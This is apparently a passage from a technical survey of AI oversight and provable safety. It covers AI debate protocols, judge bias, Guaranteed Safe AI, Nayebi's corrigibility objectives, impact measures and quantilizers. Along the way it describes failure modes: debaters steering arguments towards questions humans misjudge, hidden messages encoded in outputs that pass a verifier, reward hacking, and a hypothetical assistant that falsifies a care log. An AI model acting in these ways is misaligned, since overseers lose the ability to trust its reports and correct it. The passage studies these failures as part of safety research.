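The judge has very little to compute here, but the debaters may need unlimited computing power, because they have to know the correct count for every range. The theorem also assumes that the debaters play optimally and that the judge's final verdict is right. In practice, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question. In their small experiment, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing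 agents chose the pixels.

### Why a human oracle breaks an older proof

Under an older theorem, IP = PSPACE, a judge can settle any PSPACE question by cross-examining a single untrusted system, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once the calculation can consult a black box such as human judgement. The classic proof turns logic into algebra. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false, replaces "x and y" with the product xy, and then tests the system's claims at random values such as x = 7. This works if the judge has the whole formula. But a care worker can only judge a plan that includes a walk (1) or leaves it out (0), because a plan in which the walk is 7 has no meaning.

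Debate avoids this problem because it uses a second debater where the proof of IP = PSPACE uses algebra. Alice and Bob exchange ordinary statements, so the judge only has to answer real questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) confirms that the 2018 theorem still holds when everyone can consult an oracle, while IP = PSPACE does not.

However, real debaters have limited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the competition but requires only a realistic amount of computation from an honest debater. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of an argument. The other, Bob, names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the human answers the same number of questions whether a contract has a hundred clauses or a hundred thousand.

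This guarantee requires the whole argument to exist in a form that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. The 2018 theorem does not have this limit, because nobody writes out the full tree of possible debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may reach conclusions for which no human-checkable argument of reasonable length exists. Both debaters must also accurately predict what a human would answer at each step.

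People disagree with one another. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts that three quarters of raters would find such a flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters and compares the result with her prediction. The theorem then requires a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is to such answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most 0.01, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than 0.01K.

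The number of human answers grows as K², but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it has to estimate the share of raters who give a particular answer to within a fraction of a percentage point. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. If one changed answer among T could overturn the conclusion, K might be as large as T, and asking people about every step would then require fewer human answers.

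### Flaws that nobody can find

A debate like the one about primes does not need a full written argument, because Alice expands only the part Bob challenges. But it fails if an honest Bob cannot tell which part to challenge. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can quickly check that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong somewhere but can only guess where, so she usually wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen naturally in experiments.

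*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. She picks a subclaim and bets on whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this for several rounds, and a human judges the last and smallest claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she predicted its direction. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a probability of 90 per cent. Alice cannot expect to gain from any bet, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

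The theorem uses a number ρ to measure how fragile an argument is. Suppose the chance of misjudging each subclaim is at most p. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρp. For example, let a conclusion rest on four true subclaims. If any three are enough to support it, it takes two mistakes to overturn it, and ρ = 2. If it needs all four, one mistake is enough, and ρ = 4.

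With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost every question, whatever Bob does. For each strategy she might use, there is also a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is as small as the designer likes. She can therefore approach the honest payoff only by being right about nearly every question. If training reaches an equilibrium, and suitable arguments are almost always available, she is right with probability above 1 − 5ε for a small tolerance ε.

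Stability also determines how much training is needed. Developers need roughly $\rho^d$ debates before the rewards become informative. With d = 10, this is about a thousand debates when ρ = 2 and about a million when ρ = 4.

The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice can present it only in a fragile form. This is the safer mistake, but it excludes many mathematical proofs, because every step in them matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and debating the rest. A harder limitation is that the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the right answers. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used the wrong kind of probability to define stability. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed the error.

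Chen and colleagues criticise debate for assuming two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They cite a proof that no method with a single system can work for every calculation that uses an oracle, but they find one that works when changing any small fraction ε of the human judge's answers would not change the conclusion. The judge then needs roughly 1/ε answers. This suits a review of many studies better than it suits their opening example, a legal contract. If one bad clause in 1,000 ruins the contract, ε must be below 1/1,000, and the judge might as well check every clause. Asking several people about each clause does not help, because changing most of the answers about a single clause would still reverse the verdict.

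| Protocol | What the theorem covers | Work for the human | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Any PSPACE question | Judge the end of one line of argument | Unlimited computing power and best play |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Questions with a full argument that people could check | A fixed number of answers, or about K² if people disagree | Someone can write out the full argument |
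| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Questions with a stable argument | Judge one small claim per debate | The honest system can answer every subclaim |

### When the judge is wrong

All three protocols also need the judge to answer the small questions correctly. Nayebi objects that debate depends on a correct and unbiased judge. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to reward the right behaviour.

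Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges. Whether this works depends on why the judges make mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on average. In one case, each has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every question, and their errors are independent. In another, they share a bias, so that each is right 75 per cent of the time on nine questions in ten but only 25 per cent of the time on the tenth.

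| Judges voting | Independent errors | Shared bias, all questions | Shared bias, the tenth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| 11 | 92% | 87% | 3% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 90% | Almost 0% |

A large panel of judges is almost always right if their errors are independent. But if the judges share a bias that tends to mislead them on one question in ten, the panel's accuracy cannot rise above 90 per cent, and adding judges only makes it more likely to get that question wrong. For example, if every care worker believes that quiet residents are contented, asking a hundred of them will not reveal that a quiet resident is lonely.

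Debate could make this worse, because a system can win by steering the argument towards questions that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do alignment research. Optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and systems that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes as one another more often than people do.

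UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate protocol for a judge who is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the judge's answers with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that holds up under the worst possible errors of that size.

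The difficulty is deciding which questions to measure the error rate on. If staff would be wrong about 1 per cent of a million ordinary questions, trained debaters might ask only the 10,000 that staff get wrong. UK AISI points out that developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but developers would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

In the discussion below the proposal, the alignment writer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no independent source of right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes supply better answers. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This would be practical, but it limits caution to the most that still allows useful progress, which may be less than safety requires.

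Dai's other objection is more serious. The questions that bear on one resident's pain are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob can choose his set after hearing the topic, he could rewrite every relevant answer, and Alice could not win even if she were right. The protocol therefore seems better suited to conclusions that draw on many kinds of evidence.

### Experiments with human and model judges

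Experiments can test whether real judges are good enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The paper also reports transfer to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the p-value was 1.0, so this rise is not evidence of an effect. Debate did not consistently improve the accuracy of weaker language models as judges, and in some settings reduced it.

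Debate can also help people who start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Language models that imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. These results are encouraging about bias, but the claims had known answers that researchers could use to check the judgements.

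*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from simpler forms of assistance. In a preliminary experiment, a language model answered 75 per cent of difficult questions correctly on its own, but people who consulted it got 69 per cent right. People who also read one argument for each answer got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 participants searched online to check GPT-4's answers about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Half also received research guidance from GPT-4, but the guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

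Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023 and did not test debates with several turns, so their results are only weak evidence about the full protocols. But the results show how a shared bias could arise, since people who know that a system is usually right may read the evidence in its favour. As models improve, it will also become harder to do better than deferring to them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the study, reported no known public test in which an oversight protocol with human judges did better than consulting a modern frontier model.

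These findings complicate AISI's suggestion to give more weight to judgements that people make with more confidence. Confident judgements were more reliable after the debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*. But in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, online research raised people's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, so weighting judgements by confidence helps only if the procedure that produces the confidence favours correct answers.

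Other experiments use debate to train systems, with a model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared this with ordinary training on a model's verdicts. With ordinary training, accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With debate, it peaked about 2 percentage points higher and stayed there, which closed roughly 45 per cent of the gap to training on verified answers. Debate therefore seems to reduce over-optimisation of a flawed judge, at least on problems where a program can check the result.

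The advantage may shrink as systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in all four games oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### How much communication agreement requires

Even with good judges, people would have to convey a great deal to an AI system if they wanted it to share all their values. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different information and different prior beliefs, and exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

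$$\left|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

with probability above 1 − δ. In other words, they must expect nearly the same score. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Agreement is always possible for such agents, and one method achieves it within on the order of

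$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. Consider a small case, in which one resident and one assistant discuss safety, freedom and company, and a large case with many people and many values. The figures below set ε and δ to 0.1 and ignore constant factors.

| | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives (M) | 3 | 1,000 |
| Agents (N) | 2 | 100 |
| States (D) | 100 | 1,000,000 |
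| Lower bound | 40 bits | 33 million bits |
| Upper bound | 35 million messages | 10²⁷ messages |

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The general lower bound alone does not establish this for a long but ordinary list of values, because it grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, and 33 million bits is about four megabytes. The number of bits required becomes impossibly large if M is astronomical, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. A hundred yes-or-no facts are enough to produce about 10³⁰ states.

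A stronger bound applies to methods in which each message shifts beliefs gradually and the agents first establish shared prior beliefs. It is on the order of

$$MN^2\left(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

where ν measures how far apart the prior beliefs are. With ν = 0.5, the large case needs about 5 × 10¹² bits, or some 600 gigabytes. If D is 10³⁰, even the small case needs more than 10³⁰ bits. Fine distinctions between situations can therefore be a greater obstacle than a long list of values, though only for methods of this kind.

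An AI system may already get most of the information from its training data. A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's less technical summary, estimated that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and argued that people might only have to point to the right values. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the system gets the bits. That is true, but the commenter is right that some bits are much easier to get than others. A training set of that size could easily contain 33 million relevant bits, though it could not contain 10³⁰.

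Agents with limited computing power may also need a very large number of samples if they learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. For any sampling method, Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ by as little as ν and the method needs at least about 1/ν samples, or about a million if the difference is one part in a million. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The construction rules out a guarantee that sampling will cover every rare disaster, but it does not show that every real system will find and exploit the gaps.

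Agreement is also a weaker goal than being right. In this model, everyone has the same objectives and disagrees only about the state of the world. If the staff and the assistant all believe the falsified log, they agree without exchanging any messages, even though they are wrong.

The bounds on conveying many values at once are a reason to choose a few objectives that people can agree on and to concentrate oversight where mistakes would be most dangerous. Nayebi adds that AI systems may need to agree only with people, not with one another, which would reduce the factor N² to N. Nayebi then studies corrigibility as the small set of objectives. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down.

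## Guaranteeing a narrower property than human values

Proving that a system serves human values requires those values as an input. Several researchers therefore try to prove much narrower properties, such as that a system accepts correction, that it is at most a hundred times as likely to cause a disaster as a trusted person would be, or that it stays within a written safety limit. For a medical device, proving the last of these requires only a formula for what the device must never do.

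### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system's outputs against the specification, and produces either a proof that they comply or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The system can act only if its output passes verification, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the system or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

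Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a care-home resident pain relief. The specification is that she never has more than 50 units of the drug in her body. The world model is that her body clears at least 20 per cent of the drug each hour, and that the pump adds at most 10 units an hour, spread evenly. If she has at most 50 units now, then an hour later she has at most

$$0.8\times 50+10=50$$

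The same step applies to every later hour, so one line of arithmetic covers an unlimited future and any program that might control the pump. The model doesn't need her exact clearance rate, which can vary as long as it stays above 20 per cent. A model like this is a "sound overapproximation" because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by listing the things they might do and checking the specification against all of them.

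The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. If the resident's kidneys start to fail and she clears only 10 per cent an hour, the level can reach 55 units within an hour and eventually approach 100. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a risk of one in a thousand each hour, this lower bound is 98 per cent for a day but only 36 per cent for six weeks. They therefore recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. The backup is necessary because switching a system off can be dangerous, for example in a moving car.

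Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The limit on the drug is a level 3 specification, a hand-written rule for a limited property. A level 7 specification would settle the whole question about human values, but nobody has one. Even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm. It is sometimes easier to specify safety for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to formalise, but nobody can define what it means for the car's camera to recognise every pedestrian correctly.

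### Whether the guarantee reaches the real world

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much harder application, a machine that makes DNA to order and refuses dangerous requests.

| Component | Pain-relief pump | DNA synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Her body clears at least 20% of the drug an hour | How molecular structure is related to disease |
| Specification | Never more than 50 units | Reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxins |
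| Verifier | One line of arithmetic | A proof that each accepted sequence's risk is below a set limit |

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also thinks that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He said that a similar DNA proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, still wants formal verification to be one safety method among several.

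Another critic, Andrew Dickson, uses the example of the Perseverance lander. Its engineers proved that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the craft would land on Mars. Dickson expects guarantees about AI to have the same limit, since they will be about simplified models rather than the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about models, but argues that a model can be sound without being precise. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for instance, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would not require simulating a human body, but the test would also reject some useful sequences, including gene therapies.

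I think this reply partly succeeds. The objection about billions of parameters doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only outputs, and the protein test is far more realistic than simulating a body. But the test replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell", so it would not cover a gene for a toxin, which the original specification includes. It still needs reliable predictions about which proteins interact. Good average predictions would not be enough, just as a model of the pump could be right in 999 hours out of 1,000 and wrong in the hour when the resident's kidneys fail. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe.

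A similar disagreement concerns hidden messages. A system could encode something dangerous in a solution that passes every check. The reply proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. This could work for some mathematical tasks, but usually more than one care plan would pass the check. If 1,024 plans pass, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. The reply recommends cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which people would then have to trust.

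*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes, most importantly, that the approach is unsuited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular people do. It recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood areas, such as power grids and supply chains. Whether a resident lives well depends heavily on what she, her family and the staff do, so most of the original question is outside the approach's scope.

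### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme based on this approach. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

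The programme has since become narrower. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had stopped a plan to train specialised AI systems because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027.

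Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because it has a good precedent. An American military research programme called HACMS used formally verified software components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call invited some teams to build verified components for security-critical systems and others to attack them.

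These changes move the programme towards goals that people can already formalise, and further from human values. They don't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, since ARIA made them because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers.

### Corrigibility as five objectives

A system that people can always correct might be safe even if its objective is wrong. Under a widely used definition by Soares and others, a corrigible system must shut down when asked, not stop people from asking, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

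In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions in every environment of a class where the system can rewrite its own reward and the reward function wrongly scores some catastrophes as good. Nayebi therefore uses five separate objectives and gives each a weight.

| Objective | What it rewards | Example weight |
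|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting (+1, otherwise −1) | 400 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as usable as before (0, or a penalty of up to 1) | 300 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements (+1, otherwise −1) | 200 |
| Low impact | Leaving other goals as achievable as before (0, or a penalty of up to 1) | 100 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | 1 |

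The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

where c is the smallest impact penalty that the theorem has to rule out. The second condition, for example, ensures that lying never pays. A lie costs the system $2\alpha_3$, and the most it could gain in return is $\alpha_4$ from lower impact and $2B\alpha_5$ from the task. The example weights satisfy all three conditions when B = 1 and c = 0.1.

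Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always asks for approval, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and is as useful as possible within those limits. In the off-switch game, a robot deferred only while it was uncertain what the human wanted. This system defers even when it is certain, because deferring is its most heavily weighted objective. The drawback is that somebody has to approve every action.

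*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also recommends putting shutdown at the top of a strict order of priorities, partly because "comply with the shutdown instruction" is much less ambiguous than most moral requirements.

### When the five objectives are learned

Developers would have to train a model to estimate most of these objectives. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in one round, meaning an unapproved action, a lie or a side effect, is at most

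$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the weighted total. Each margin Δ is the net loss the system would take from one kind of failure if that failure helped its other objectives as much as possible. With the example weights, the margins are 298, 298 and 8.

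Suppose planning is perfect and each learned objective is wrong by at most e. The weighted total can then be wrong by up to 1,001e, and the limit on the failure probability is about 527e. Keeping that limit below one per cent requires every objective to be accurate to within about 0.00002. Larger weights hardly help, because they also magnify the errors. Multiplying all four safety weights by ten lowers the limit only to about 435e.

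Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, but the theorem limits the largest error over every possible history. As with reward models, a low average error does not guarantee a low worst-case error. Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation. That may be true, but no ordinary method guarantees a low error on every history.

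The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It multiplies the value of each later round by a discount factor γ, and every margin must exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

The third margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is larger than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, which means each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the round before. The upper bound on the failure probability then grows more than ninefold with each extra round. A separate upper bound on the probability that people gradually lose control is never below 61 per cent and is 99.5 per cent for 100 rounds. The single-round theorem still provides a useful design for one decision, but a care-home assistant has to make thousands of decisions.

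### Why a corrigible system can still do harm

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible system can make people worse off on average, and a system that resists shutdown can make them better off.

Suppose the assistant proposes moving residents to new rooms. Half of the moves are worth 10 points to the resident and half are worth −20. The assistant asks the staff before every move, never lies and would stop immediately if anyone objected. If tired staff approve every request, the average move is worth −5 points to the resident.

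Two further assumptions restore the benefit in a single round. Vigilance means that the human switches the system off whenever, given everything she has observed, she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown. Caution means that shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. Vigilant staff get 5 points on average if they can tell good moves from bad ones, and 0 if they can't, because they should then refuse every move. The theorem guarantees only that the average is not negative, so an assistant whose every proposal is refused would satisfy the guarantee.

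For many rounds, the condition for benefit is almost impossible to meet, because the system's expected usefulness must be at least B in every safe situation, and B is the maximum. Even a system that reached this maximum would have no margin for error.

Vigilance is a demanding assumption because the staff must know what is good for each resident and draw the right conclusion from what they see. The truthfulness objective gives them only limited help because it penalises false statements, and "the log shows no falls this week" is true if nobody recorded the falls. The theorem therefore relies on a person, rather than a formula, to apply human values correctly at every decision. The experiments on human judges give good reason to doubt that people can always do this.

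### Limits on side effects

Nayebi's fourth objective is an impact measure, which penalises a system for changing the world more than its task requires. An impact measure could prevent many disasters without anyone having to list them. For example, a robot building a house for a homeless family would not strip the neighbours' houses for materials.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, discusses a proposal to measure a system's impact by comparing the expected state of the world under its plan with the expected state if it does nothing. Good results also count as impact under this measure. If a robot builds a house for a family, living there might affect the family's careers and the local economy, so the robot could lower its impact by building the house and then locking the family out.

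Nayebi's measure has a related problem. It averages how much the chances of achieving various other goals change, counting increases and decreases alike. Suppose there are two such goals, reaching the garden and telephoning a relative. If the assistant moves a resident upstairs and her chance of reaching the garden falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the penalty is 0.25. If it teaches her to use a walking frame and her chance rises from 0.8 to 1, the penalty is 0.1. With the example weights, that penalty subtracts 10 points, while the task objective can vary by only 2, so the assistant would not teach her to use the frame.

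Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal, such as the family living in the house. This would help, but it wouldn't exempt exactly the effects people find acceptable. A badly designed house might later collapse, and that would be exempt as a consequence of building it. Spending money on materials would still count as a side effect, though most people would accept it. To tell acceptable effects from unacceptable ones, the system would have to ask people.

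### Choosing at random from the best plans

Another way to limit harm is to limit how hard a system optimises. Bostrom suggested that a system could stop at the first plan that is good enough. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the first plan a system considers might be extreme. If a system accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of making 1,234,567 paperclips, it could first consider making as many as physically possible and accept that plan.

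MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced an alternative by Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. Her motivating example was a system that tries to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that experienced care workers would write. It ranks these plans by the written objective, then picks one at random from the best fraction q.

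If care workers choose plan a with probability γ(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most γ(a)/q. So for any cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

If q = 0.01 and a care worker's plan leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer's plan leads to disaster at most one time in 10,000.

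This calculation doesn't depend on what the cost is, so it covers broken hips, falsified logs, loneliness and harms nobody has thought of. Jin and colleagues' theorem also covered every reward function, but their method needed someone to supply the right one. Here nobody has to supply the cost. People need only a reason to believe that the trusted plans seldom cause serious harm, and long experience of ordinary care could provide one. Of the results so far, this is the closest to a guarantee that transfers to unwritten human values.

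The method also deals well with policy C, the plan for permanent bed rest with a falsified log. C was one draft in 10,000, and two drafts in 100 were good plans worth 90 points. The top-scoring 1% of drafts is therefore 99% good plans and 1% C. A quantilizer that samples from this group chooses C 1% of the time and averages 89.2 points, while choosing the top-scoring draft from a large enough batch selects C and gets 10 points.

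Taylor and colleagues report that quantilizing is the best strategy in the worst case for the unknown cost, given that the average trusted action has a low expected cost. An adversary choosing where the cost falls would put it on the action whose probability had increased most. The best defence is to increase no action's probability by more than a fixed factor and, within that limit, to favour the actions with the highest scores.

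The bound becomes weak in several situations:

- **Many decisions.** A risk of one in 10,000 per plan can add up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 plans. For the care workers, it would be about one per cent.
- **Disasters that take several steps.** Suppose a disaster needs three unusual actions in a row, and care workers take each with probability 0.01. Their risk is one in a million. But if the system quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01, and the unusual action scores highest each time, the disaster is certain. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this.
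- **Tasks that need exceptional plans.** If only one trusted plan in a billion would cure dementia, q must be about one in a billion for the system to have a good chance of choosing it. The bound on a one-in-a-million risk is then 1,000, which is useless for a probability.
- **Costs that can be negative.** If the harms and benefits of trusted plans cancel out on average, the quantilizer could still select the harmful ones. The bound then has to use the expected harm alone, which may be large.

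Taylor and colleagues see choosing a trusted distribution as the main problem. A random draw from it must be safe, and a random draw from its best hundredth must be likely to solve the task. It is plausible that a distribution could meet both conditions for writing a care plan, but much less plausible for research that no human has managed to do.

### What no verifier can decide

Some properties are precise but still too hard to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects results of this kind.

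| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Simple properties of a common type of neural network | NP-complete |
| Formulas in linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Simple properties of one kind of idealised transformer, the design behind language models | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Non-trivial properties of sufficiently expressive programs | Undecidable |

Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method always finds them in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and EXPSPACE-complete problems definitely have no such method. An undecidable problem has no method that always gives the right answer, however long it runs.

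Nayebi uses a standard argument to show that long-run safety is undecidable. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does something catastrophic if the program ever stops and otherwise does nothing. A verifier that could always determine whether such agents were safe could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

None of these results depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The undecidability and EXPSPACE results need no unproved assumption. The conclusion that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general method depends on weaker assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which are still open. The earlier limit of 0.63 for assistance games also relied on a different assumption, and Nayebi's lower bound on communication holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. The refutation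 does remove the argument that verifying a neural network must take exponential time in the worst case because solving logic puzzles does.

These are worst-case results about whole classes of systems, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that restricted systems may be easy to verify. The pump is one example, since a single line of arithmetic proved how it would behave for all time. Designers can also refuse to run any system that lacks a proof. The verifier then only has to check a proof found by someone else, which Dalrymple and colleagues note takes only a few hundred lines of code. This rule will reject some safe systems, but it never requires anyone to solve the undecidable problem. Ammann's programme takes a similar approach to neural networks. An AI system searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the property, and a small trusted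 program checks it.

Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to systems that are easy to verify, and proposes checking any system over a limited number of steps instead. Nayebi claims that a randomised test can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, which seems too strong. An agent could pick random settings for the switches in a logic puzzle and misbehave only if those settings solve it. Its risk is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and nobody has a fast general method for finding that out. Random tests can establish that a violation is rare. For example, 3,000 independent runs without one give 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below about one in 1,000, if the tests resemble real use.

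### Where human values re-enter

Each of these properties answers part of the original question and relies on human judgement for the rest.

| Property | What remains for people to judge |
|---|---|
| Staying within a safety specification | Which limits to set, and how much risk to accept |
| Corrigibility | Whether to approve each action |
| Low impact | Which changes are acceptable |
| Quantilization | Whose behaviour is safe enough to copy, and what the written score should reward |

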